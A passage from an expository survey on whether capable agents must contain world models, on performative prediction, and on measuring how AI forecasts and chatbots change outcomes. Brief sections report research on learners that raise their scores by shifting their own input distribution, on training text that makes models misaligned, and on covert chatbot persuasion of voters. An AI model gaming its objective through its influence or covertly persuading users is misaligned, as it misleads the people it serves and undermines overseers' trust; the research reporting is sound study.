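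For each internal state of the agent, the observer lists the environment states that can occur with it in the closed part and treats the list as the agent's belief. Suppose a thermostat's heater raises the room by one degree per step when it is on, and the room cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat switches off at 21 °C and on at 19 °C. The closed part then contains four combinations, which give two beliefs:

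| Thermostat | Temperatures it can occur with |
|---|---|
| On | 19 °C or 20 °C |
| Off | 20 °C or 21 °C |

These attributed beliefs update consistently. When the thermostat is on, the attributed belief is that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, so after one more step of heating it should be at 20 or 21 °C. If the sensor then reads 21 °C, the thermostat switches off. The new attributed belief, "20 or 21 °C", is less precise than the reading but consistent with it. The theorem shows that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as updating its beliefs consistently and always believing that its goal is met. The main step of the proof shows that a belief never rules out the true state as long as the pair stays in the closed part.

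The theorem applies to every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the belief attributed to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. Many systems fall in between, and the theorem doesn't measure how far a given system is from a doorstop. It also covers only deterministic systems, and Virgo and colleagues don't think the extension to random ones is obvious.

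An auditor could interpret an AI system in this way even if its users react to everything it does. But the auditor must decide what counts as the agent and what its goal is, and different choices lead the auditor to attribute different beliefs to the system. The auditor must also know how the environment behaves to work out which states belong in the closed part. The theorem is therefore little help to researchers who hope to extract a model from a system to learn about the world or the system's plans.

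The proof takes the agent as given and doesn't compare it with alternatives. It therefore still applies when people respond to the agent's policy, because their responses are part of how the environment behaves. But those people might behave differently if the agent had another policy, so the beliefs attributed to the agent don't show whether it could foresee the effects of changing its policy.

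## Must an agent that copes with change have learned a causal model?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, show that an agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had some new treatment, so she must reconsider what each symptom means. If she can do this in any ward without trial and error, she presumably knows how treatments, diseases and symptoms affect one another. Richens and Everitt describe the result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. Its conclusion is more useful because an observer can reconstruct the model from the agent's behaviour, but the theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment.

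### What the theorem requires

The theorem represents the world as a causal influence diagram with one decision, one utility and any number of other variables. The diagram must include every common cause. A change to the world is a "local intervention", which replaces a variable's value with some function of that value. For example, it might set rain to "yes", or swap "yes" and "no". A change can also be a mixture, in which one of several interventions is selected at random. The agent learns which change has occurred and responds with a policy. An observer who knows the utility function and sees the agent's policy for every possible mixture then tries to reconstruct the world.

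If all those policies are optimal, the observer can almost always recover every arrow and every probability among the utility's ancestors, which are the variables with a path of arrows leading to the utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how much the utility varies but never its average. If the policies fall short of the optimum by up to δ, the observer recovers an approximate model and may miss weak causal links. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

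The agent has learned a causal model only in the sense that its policies for all the changes, taken together, contain the same information as the model. It could store those policies as a list, as in Harwood's version of the good regulator theorem.

The theorem assumes that the best policy depends on how the world is, since otherwise an agent could cope with every change by ignoring it. It also assumes that no descendant of the decision is an ancestor of the utility, which excludes mediated decision tasks. Under this second condition, which the paper calls Assumption 1, the decision may affect the utility directly, as a guess affects whether the guesser gets paid, but not by way of the environment. Image classification satisfies the condition, but moving a box does not. Markov decision processes generally don't satisfy it either, because their actions affect rewards through later states.

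Richens and Everitt state this restriction when they set up the problem and again among the paper's limitations. Their abstract and conclusion omit it, and the conclusion refers to "any agent capable of robustly solving a decision task". Later writers have overlooked the restriction. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, cite the theorem in arguing that agents need models for reasoning about "actions, mediation, and distribution shifts".

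A small example shows that Assumption 1 does more than simplify the proofs. Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to extend to mediated tasks because they thought the assumption "does not play a major role beyond simplifying the proofs".

### Reading a probability from a switch

Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether Y will be 0 or 1, and nothing for a wrong guess. The probability that Y = 1 is 0.3, so the agent guesses 0. Now mix this natural world, with weight q, with a world in which something forces Y to be 1. In the mixture, the probability that Y = 1 is

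0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q.

The agent guesses 1 when q is below 5/7 and 0 when q is above it, because the two outcomes are equally likely at q = 5/7. An observer who doesn't know the original probability p can find this switch by trying different mixtures, then calculate p = 1 − 1/(2q) = 0.3.

An imperfect agent's behavior gives a less precise estimate of p. If its expected earnings may be up to 0.05 below the best possible, it could switch anywhere between q ≈ 0.68 and q = 0.75, and the observer's estimate would lie between about 0.26 and 0.33.

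To find causal links, the observer repeats the procedure while fixing other variables. If the probability inferred from the switch is 0.3 when X is held at 0 and 0.9 when X is held at 1, then X affects Y. A barometer reading is correlated with rain, but forcing the needle to "stormy" doesn't change the chance of rain. An agent that copes with this change must stop relying on the needle, so the observer can infer from its behaviour that the barometer doesn't cause rain.

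### When the guess affects the outcome

Now let the guess itself affect Y, as when people hear a forecast and react to it. Let a₀ be the probability that Y = 1 after a guess of 0, and a₁ the probability after a guess of 1. In the mixture, guessing 1 earns qa₁ + (1 − q) on average and guessing 0 earns q(1 − a₀). These are equal when

q = 1/(2 − a₀ − a₁),

so the switch reveals only the sum a₀ + a₁. The table shows three worlds in which the sum is 0.6.

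| Effect of the guess | a₀ | a₁ | Earnings from guessing 0 | Earnings from guessing 1 | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 5/7 |
| Self-fulfilling | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5/7 |
| Self-negating | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5/7 |

Guessing 0 is better by 0.4 in all three worlds, and the agent's choice depends only on this difference. Other interventions on Y don't distinguish the worlds either, because swapping Y's two values reverses the sign of the difference in every world, and forcing Y to a fixed value makes the difference 1 or −1, depending only on the value chosen. An optimal agent therefore behaves identically in all three worlds under every mixture the theorem allows, and an observer can't tell whether its guesses are self-fulfilling, self-defeating or have no effect on Y.

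These exceptions don't depend on finely tuned probabilities, because almost any pair of probabilities has the same sum as infinitely many other pairs. The theorem as stated is therefore false without Assumption 1. The agent may know exactly how its guesses affect Y, but it doesn't need that knowledge to cope with these changes.

The observer can still learn about things the guess doesn't affect. Suppose Y is a traffic jam, and the sum a₀ + a₁ is 0.6 on dry days and 1.4 on wet ones. The observer can find both numbers by fixing the weather. If the agent can't see the weather, and the observer learns from its switch in the natural world that the sum is 0.76, it must rain on 20% of days, since 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.76.

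A different payment would reveal the effect of the guess. Suppose the agent earns 1 whenever Y = 1, whatever it guessed, but pays a fee c for guessing 1. It will guess 1 only if a₁ − a₀ is greater than c. In the self-fulfilling world it stops guessing 1 at c = 0.4, so a₁ − a₀ = 0.4. Since a₀ + a₁ = 0.6, a₀ is 0.1 and a₁ is 0.5. The observer therefore needs either a second goal or some prior knowledge of what the guess does.

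### Mediated tasks with known effects

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version of the theorem for agents whose actions affect their environment. The assumptions behind their method appear in an earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. The observer must already know which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects those variables, and their full probability tables. The method recovers tables only for the remaining variables.

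In one example from the workshop paper, an AI system controls a sprinkler. It knows the month, which affects the chance of rain, and its utility depends on whether the grass is wet and whether it used the sprinkler. The grass is the only part of the environment that the sprinkler directly affects. An observer can therefore use the system's policies to work out how likely rain is in each month, but must already know how rain and the sprinkler make the grass wet.

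In another example, the decision affects B, B affects A, and the agent earns 1 if its decision matches A. To learn about A, the observer considers changes that fix B. These cut the path from the decision to A, leaving an ordinary guessing task, and the switch comes at 5/7 as before. The observer never tests the decision's effect on B and so has to supply it.

In the guessing game, the guess directly affects Y, so the workshop method would take a₀ and a₁ as inputs and have nothing left to recover. The result can still be informative about a long causal chain, where the action may directly affect only one or two variables. It is least informative about forecasts that directly change their own outcomes.

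Delayed effects are easier to recover. The workshop paper extends the method to partially observable Markov decision processes, in which an agent acts repeatedly and sees only part of the state. It treats the previous decision as an ordinary variable that the observer can set. If drivers react to yesterday's forecast, for example, the observer can fix that forecast at different values and see how today's policy changes. The observer still needs to know how today's decision affects today's other variables, but not how it affects tomorrow's.

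This extension assumes that the transition probabilities don't change over time. Ceriscioli and Mohan illustrate the problem with this assumption using a farm where irrigation makes the soil wetter in the dry season but has no effect in the rainy season. An observer who studied two rainy days would conclude that irrigation never matters. One remedy is to add the season to the state, but the agent must then also have good policies for changes of season.

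The method also works with several agents. An observer who has the optimal policies of one robust agent can treat the other agents' decisions as ordinary variables, reconstruct the whole diagram, and work out every agent's best policy. The theorem allows the first agent's actions to affect what the others do, but the others' policies must stay fixed while the observer varies the first agent's situation. Rivals who adjust their policies to the first agent's policy would violate this condition.

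### Many goals instead of one

*General agents contain world models* (2025) allows actions to affect the environment and doesn't require the observer to know their effects. It can do so because it assumes the agent can pursue many different goals. The environment is a Markov process without a fixed reward, and the theorem recovers the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

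The proof uses goals that can be met in either of two incompatible ways. Suppose a robot's attempt to open a stuck door succeeds 30% of the time. Its goal is to bet correctly, before making ten attempts, on whether at most k or more than k of them will succeed. The probability of at most two successes is 0.38 and the probability of at most three is 0.65, so a competent robot bets on "more than k" when k is 2 and "at most k" when k is 3. The switch shows that about three attempts in ten succeed.

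The agent doesn't have to be optimal. Suppose that for every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If the true transition probability is P, the error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is about 0.07. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate must have learned P to within about 0.02 if it can pursue goals with 10,001 steps. But when P is small, the error can be large compared with P, so an agent may perform well without having learned that an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster.

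A second theorem in the paper shows that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next move, its policy puts no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

These goals would distinguish the three worlds in the guessing game. The agent's bets on how often Y = 1 in a hundred rounds after guessing 0, and in a hundred rounds after guessing 1, would reveal a₀ and a₁ separately. But the theorem assumes the environment is stationary, meaning that an action taken in a given state has the same effect on the hundredth attempt as on the first. Drivers who hear a hundred jam warnings in a row may stop listening, and the service's hundredth warning would then have a different effect from the first.

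The agent must also be able to get from any state of the environment to any other. This condition fails if someone permanently stops trusting the agent after one false forecast.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* points out that the goals in the 2025 proof test whether an agent can tell which of two events is more likely, and don't require it to move intelligently around the world. The theorem's conclusion that capable agents contain predictive models is therefore less surprising than it first appears, because the theorem assumes agents that can already make many predictions. The 2026 paper also gives a limit on what an observer can recover when the agent sees only part of the state. If every state looks the same to the agent, its optimal policies may not depend on the transition probabilities at all.

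### Average performance and reports that nobody reads

An agent that does well on most goals may still fail badly at a few. Nayebi (2026) proves in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that low average regret is enough, even if the agent randomises. The proof again uses bets. If an event has an 80% chance, betting on it wins 80% of the time and betting against it wins 20%, so an agent that always bets against it has a success rate 75% below the best possible. If an agent's average shortfall on such bets is 3%, it can make the wrong bet at most 4% of the time.

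In fully observed environments, this is enough to recover the average effect of each action, under assumptions much like those of the 2025 theorem, but not what a given action did on a particular occasion. Suppose a jam is equally likely whether or not the traffic service issues a warning. Warnings might have no effect, or each one might either prevent a jam that would have happened or cause one that wouldn't have, equally often. Nayebi uses a pair of models with this structure to show that the two cases can have the same transition probabilities.

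For partially observed environments, Nayebi has the agent also report "left" or "right" to place its bet. The environment ignores this report. Nayebi argues that adding it loses no generality, because any agent could privately commit to one of two plans before acting. That is reasonable for a private commitment, but people read a published forecast and may respond to it.

Under these conditions, an agent's memory must distinguish any two histories that call for opposite and confident bets, or the agent will lose on at least one of them. Suppose the same forecast from a traffic service makes a jam unlikely when drivers trust the service and likely when they don't. To bet well on what follows that forecast, the service must keep track of whether drivers currently trust it. The theorem covers this case as long as the bet stays private.

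Simple bets reveal only which outcome is more likely. A forecaster will bet on a jam whether its chance is 60% or 90%. Nayebi therefore adds bets against a lottery with a known chance of winning, λ. If an agent prefers the bet on a jam when λ is below 0.6 and the lottery when λ is above 0.6, we can infer that the chance of a jam is 60%. With ten evenly spaced values of λ and an average regret of 0.01, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the recovered probabilities is at most 0.15.

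Now suppose drivers do read the report. In a simple bet, the service reports "jam" or "clear" and wins if the report is right. Its choice depends only on the sum of the chances of a jam after the two reports, as in the guessing game. In a lottery bet, "jam" wins when there is a jam and "clear" wins with probability λ regardless of the traffic, so the service switches reports where λ equals the chance of a jam after the report "jam". Swapping the roles of the two reports reveals the chance after "clear". An observer could therefore recover both effects from lottery bets if drivers react only to the published word. If they also know the terms of the bet and react to what the service stands to gain, the chance of a jam may change with λ.

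### How much a single policy reveals

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) shows how much a single policy for one goal tells an observer about the environment. Suppose the environment has n states, the agent can take m actions in each, and the observer initially considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely. Learning which deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal then gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. The result holds for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same in every state.

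With three states and two actions, there are eight such policies. Each is optimal in exactly an eighth of all possible environments, so learning which is optimal provides 3 bits of information about the environment. Describing the environment fully takes twelve separate probabilities, so one optimal policy reveals very little of it.

The proof compares two policies by swapping the transition probabilities of the actions on which they differ. Each policy then does as well in the new environment as the other did in the old one, so the two policies must be optimal in equal shares of environments. This argument assumes that a policy affects the agent's success only through the transitions its actions cause. If people also respond to the policy itself, swapping the actions' probabilities may not swap the two policies' results.

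The number of bits could stay the same in that case. If the observer initially considers each of the eight policies equally likely to be the best, learning which one is best still provides 3 bits. But the information would be about the results of whole policies and might be misleading about single actions. In the two-action game from Bell and colleagues, for example, the best policy always plays the action with the lower reward.

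### When others anticipate the policy

The 2025 theorem can also fail when people respond to the policy. Suppose a poker player's bluffs work 25% of the time if opponents know the player bluffs constantly, and 75% of the time if they know the player rarely bluffs. As with the robot and the door, an observer tries to measure the success rate by asking the player to bet on the next ten bluffs.

A player who bets on "at most four successes" can then bluff constantly and win the bet with probability 0.92, while one who bets on "more than four" can bluff rarely and win with probability 0.98. When the threshold is five, these probabilities are reversed. The player therefore switches bets between four and five, and the observer concludes that bluffs work about half the time, which is wrong for both ways of playing. The proof relies on the probabilities of winning the two bets adding up to 1, as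 they would in a stationary environment. Here they add up to 1.9, because the player can choose a policy that helps whichever bet they made.

If opponents learn only from past play, the observer can include the player's reputation in the state. A bluff then has one success rate for each reputation, and the theorem applies again if there are finitely many reputations and the player can always get from any one to any other. This doesn't work if opponents respond to something that past play doesn't record, such as a program's code. Two programs could then have the same history, and so the same state, but different chances of success with their next bluff.

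An observer could instead treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision, as Richens and Everitt mention for Markov decision processes. That decision would then affect the utility through people's responses, so the 2024 theorem wouldn't apply. The workshop version of Ceriscioli and Mohan's method would apply only if the observer already knew how people respond to each policy.

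## How strongly do today's AI systems change what they predict?

Finding out how people respond to an AI system's policies requires measurement. For forecasts, the main quantity to measure is the slope of the reaction function f. The traffic service faces a slope of −0.6, so raising its forecast by ten percentage points lowers the chance of a jam by six. The slope also affects whether retraining converges and how much a scoring rule can encourage a forecaster to exaggerate.

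Researchers have measured some large effects of current AI systems on what people click, think and give. These effects are related to the slope but don't determine it. There seems to be no published estimate of the slope for an AI forecast of a market, an election or a bank run.

### Estimating the reaction function

The most reliable way to measure the slope is to choose forecasts at random, since past records usually don't reveal it. Suppose the traffic service tosses a coin each evening to decide which of two numbers to announce, then compares how often the road jams after each. The table shows roughly how many evenings it needs to estimate the slope with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.1.

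| Forecasts compared | Chance of a jam after each | Evenings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.56 and 0.44 | 2,460 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.62 and 0.38 | 590 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.68 and 0.32 | 240 |

The first comparison would take almost seven years. The last would take eight months, but every announcement would be wrong by 48 points. Drivers would probably stop believing the service, which would change f. Showing different numbers to different drivers on the same evening wouldn't help, because they all share one road. A lender has an easier task, because an applicant's chance of repaying depends mainly on the interest rate that results from the forecast about them, and thousands of people may apply each month.

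Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe two other situations in which the effect can be estimated from records, if they include the forecasts as well as the features and outcomes. In one, forecasts take only certain values, as they would if the traffic service rounded them to the nearest ten points. Two evenings with almost identical conditions might have unrounded forecasts of 44.9% and 45.1%, but drivers would hear 40% before one and 50% before the other. If the road jams on 56% of evenings with unrounded forecasts just below 45% and on 50% of those just above, the ten-point rise in the announced forecast caused the six-point drop in jams, which gives a slope of −0.6.

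In the other situation, the forecasting model is more complicated than the real relationship between features and outcomes. If the chance of a jam would otherwise rise smoothly with rainfall, but the forecasts wobble, then matching wobbles in the frequency of jams must come from the forecasts. The analysis assumes that forecasts don't change the features, and it leaves for later work the cases where one person's forecast affects someone else's outcome.

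A company can also introduce a system in some places before others. Suppose jams fall from 80% of evenings to 50% in a city that gets the traffic service, and from 80% to 75% in a similar city that doesn't. Something else presumably caused the five-point fall in the second city, so the service's own effect is about 25 points. Hospitals need a similar correction because, as Fybish and Susnjak point out, an ageing population changes their data whether or not they use a predictive model. Comparing the two cities shows the effect of having a forecast instead of none, but to estimate the slope, the company would have to announce different forecasts in different cities.

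Kehrenberg and colleagues note that modelling people's reactions from samples introduces estimation error. But even a rough estimate can help a lot. Suppose the traffic service has seen jams on 32% of evenings after announcing 0.8, and it wrongly estimates the slope as −0.4. It will then announce about 0.46, and the true probability will be about 0.53, so the error falls from 48 percentage points to seven.

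### How far can a platform move its users?

Many AI systems rank or recommend things instead of announcing probabilities, so their influence has no single slope. *Performative Power* (2022) introduced a more general measure. It compares a platform's current conduct with each alternative the platform could adopt. For each alternative a, we calculate how much every user's outcome would change, ignoring the direction, and take the average. Performative power is the largest of these averages:

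max over a of (1/n) Σ E|z₀(i) − zₐ(i)|,

where n is the number of users, z₀(i) is user i's outcome under the current conduct, zₐ(i) is the outcome under the alternative, and E denotes an expected value.

The same formula works for evenings instead of users. If the traffic service now announces 0.5 but could announce anything from 0 to 1, it can raise the chance of a jam to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2, so its performative power is at least 0.3. If it can change its forecast by only 0.1, the lower bound is 0.06. Performative power depends on how far the platform can change its forecast as well as on the slope. These are lower bounds because a change in the forecast could cause jams on some evenings and prevent them on others, and those effects would cancel in the average jam rate.

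Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured such a lower bound for web search. They recruited 85 people to use a browser extension that randomly rearranged Google and Bing results before showing them. Over five months, the extension recorded about 57,000 clicks. Google's first result received 43% of clicks in its usual place but only 24% when the extension swapped it with the second. Swapping it with the third reduced its clicks by more than half. Google can therefore change the chance of a click on its top result by at least 19 percentage points with a rearrangement that early testers didn't seem to notice.

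Whichever result came first received the most clicks, so every ordering was close to performatively stable. If a search engine ranked pages by predicted clicks and then checked those predictions against its own records, the records could support several different rankings. Google's usual order still contained information, since its top result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there. The researchers recruited people they had contacted personally, but the European Commission had found a similar effect in the UK when a result dropped two places.

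An effect can also look small or large depending on the baseline. *Performative Power* uses older data on search advertisements, in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per viewing. That is less than half a percentage point, but 21% of the second slot's average click rate.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a browser extension to hide Google's AI-written search summaries from a randomly chosen group among 1,065 American participants, who each took part for up to two weeks. Google produced summaries for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary links when they could see the summary and 0.61 when it was hidden. The number of searches didn't change, so the summaries removed about one click for every ten searches overall. Participants were equally satisfied with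 and without them.

An earlier study used the staggered introduction of these summaries, comparing traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in other languages. Agarwal and Sen object that something else could have affected only the English articles during those months, a problem that randomising avoids. Their result measures influence, but not a forecast's effect on its own accuracy, because the summaries don't predict clicks.

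### What persuasion experiments can tell us

A public forecast usually affects the outcome it predicts by changing what people believe or do. Persuasion experiments provide the closest large body of evidence on AI's ability to influence people in this way.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated the policy again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, AI moved their ratings by about 14 points, and elite competitive debaters moved them by about 8. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7.

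AI lost its advantage over the best debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Its conversations contained about 37 checkable claims on average without these limits, compared with 12 with them. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. If this also holds for forecasts, people will at first react to bad forecasts much as they do to good ones, and will react differently only once there is a track record.

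Most of the effect on attitudes faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. This would reduce the influence of an election forecast published months before the vote, but it matters less for a forecast of a bank run, which needs to convince depositors for only an afternoon. The effect also varies between models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Overall, the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. A company that replaces its model may therefore change how its users react.

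These experiments guarantee that participants discuss the chosen topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that guarantee. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved support for a proposed basic income by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

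Lack of exposure explains only part of this gap. The chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the covert group, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested questions to encourage talk about the economy. But even for the people it did reach, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. The covert messages were also shorter, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing mattered too, because participants rated the policy immediately after the open conversation. Among people with whom the chatbot had an opening to raise the topic within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving the covert message was about two fifths that of the open conversation.

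More persistent persuasion might have worked better, but users would have been more likely to notice. Even with this restrained version, they were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it.

Persuasion is only a proxy for the effect of a forecast. The chatbots argued for a particular side, while a forecaster may just state a number, and drivers can act on that number without changing their opinions. People also look up forecasts deliberately, so exposure may be much less of an obstacle than it was for covert persuasion. The slope depends on how many people see the forecast, how many of them respond, and how much their response changes the outcome, and a persuasion experiment helps mainly with estimating the second of these. Suppose 10% of drivers check the traffic service, a forecast ten points higher makes 4% of them take another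 road, and each 1% reduction in traffic lowers the chance of a jam by five points. Traffic then falls by 0.4% and the chance of a jam by two points, which gives a slope of −0.2.

### Do AI forecasts move markets or crowds?

People now have good reason to pay attention to AI forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 in the second quarter of 2025, and chance could easily explain the remaining gap. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a separate benchmark, which compares AI with exceptionally accurate human forecasters.

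AI forecasts are also becoming public. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows probabilities and reasoning from three AI forecasters next to forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community. Anyone can read these forecasts before the events happen, so the forecasts could in principle affect the events.

Accuracy tournaments can't show whether today's AI systems change what they predict, because a good record doesn't show what caused the outcomes, as with the two newspapers' forecasts of bank runs. Even a forecast that only a bot's owner sees can move a share price if the owner trades on it.

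A publisher could measure the effect of publication by collecting forecasts privately and publishing a random half of them. Suppose that events with a 30% forecast happen 30% of the time when the forecast stays private and 36% of the time when it is public. Publication would then have added six percentage points. The publisher would need about 500 questions with a 30% forecast in each half for that difference to be twice its standard error.

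To estimate the slope, the publisher would also have to vary the number people see. It could do this without publishing false forecasts by choosing at random between two models whose forecasts differ. If one gives an event a 30% chance and the other 40%, either number is a real forecast, and the random selection doesn't depend on how likely the event is. This works well for many small, separate events, but not for a presidential election or a financial crisis, which gives researchers only one outcome.

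### Models that change their own training data

An AI system can also affect the data that it or its successors learn from. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, a 2020 paper by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, called this auto-induced distributional shift. They ran small simulations, including one of a content recommender, to see when a learner would exploit its influence. Adding meta-learning, an outer process that improves the learning itself, could lead a system to raise its score by changing its inputs. Moving learners between separate environments reduced the incentive, because a learner no longer benefited from the changes it had caused. The simulations showed that such incentives can appear unexpectedly, but they didn't measure how much real recommenders change their users.

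Language models, a more recent example, learn from huge amounts of text, some of which predicts that AI systems will deceive or harm people. A model might learn from these predictions how AI systems behave and then behave that way itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. The differences shrank but didn't disappear after post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour.

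This is good evidence that predictions about AI can be self-fulfilling, because the researchers controlled the text and trained separate models on it. But they added many documents, so we can infer little from the 36-point difference about the effect of one more pessimistic article. They also tested only the half of the feedback loop in which text affects a model's behaviour. In the other half, a model's behaviour affects what people write about AI, which then enters the next model's training data. There seems to be no published estimate of how strong that second effect is.

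The strength of the whole loop determines whether the problem grows. Suppose a model's misalignment score rises by 10 points, and the resulting articles raise the next model's score by 2. At that rate, the next increases would be 0.4 and 0.08 points, and the effect would soon die out. It would grow only if each increase caused a larger one in the next model. Developers can also weaken the loop by changing the mix of documents, while the traffic service can't choose its drivers.

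### Small effects on millions of people

One answer to one person rarely affects much beyond that person's choices, but the same answer to millions of people can matter even if it hardly changes what each of them does, because its errors don't cancel. Suppose a million depositors each consult a different adviser, and each adviser's mistake randomly raises or lowers the depositor's chance of withdrawing by one percentage point. The average change will typically be about a thousandth of a point. If all the depositors instead consult one model whose mistake always raises the chance by one point, there will be about 10,000 extra withdrawals.

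Velez and colleagues similarly note that their small covert effect could matter in a close election. A shift of one percentage point among 10 million voters is 100,000 votes. However, their estimate for votes is also compatible with no effect, and their chatbot argued in both directions, depending on the user's initial view. A company that wanted to help one party across many issues would have to change many answers, which would give outside auditors more chances to catch it.

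People also react to one another, which experiments on separate individuals don't measure. If every 100 withdrawals frighten another 80 depositors into withdrawing, those frighten another 64, and so on, the total is five times the initial number. The model's one-point mistake then causes a five-point rise in withdrawals. On a road, people's reactions to one another reduce the effect instead, because drivers who leave make the road more attractive to others. When an outcome has several fixed points, a small change can determine which one is reached, as when the newspaper starts with a forecast of 61% instead of 59%.

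The influence of a model's general policy is even harder to measure. Velez and colleagues mention growing concern about generative engine optimisation in politics, in which people design online material to influence what chatbots say. These people respond to how chatbots choose and use sources rather than to any single answer, so randomly changing individual answers would miss the effect. To measure it, a company would have to change how its model selects sources for a whole country or language, then wait, perhaps for months, while writers noticed and adapted.
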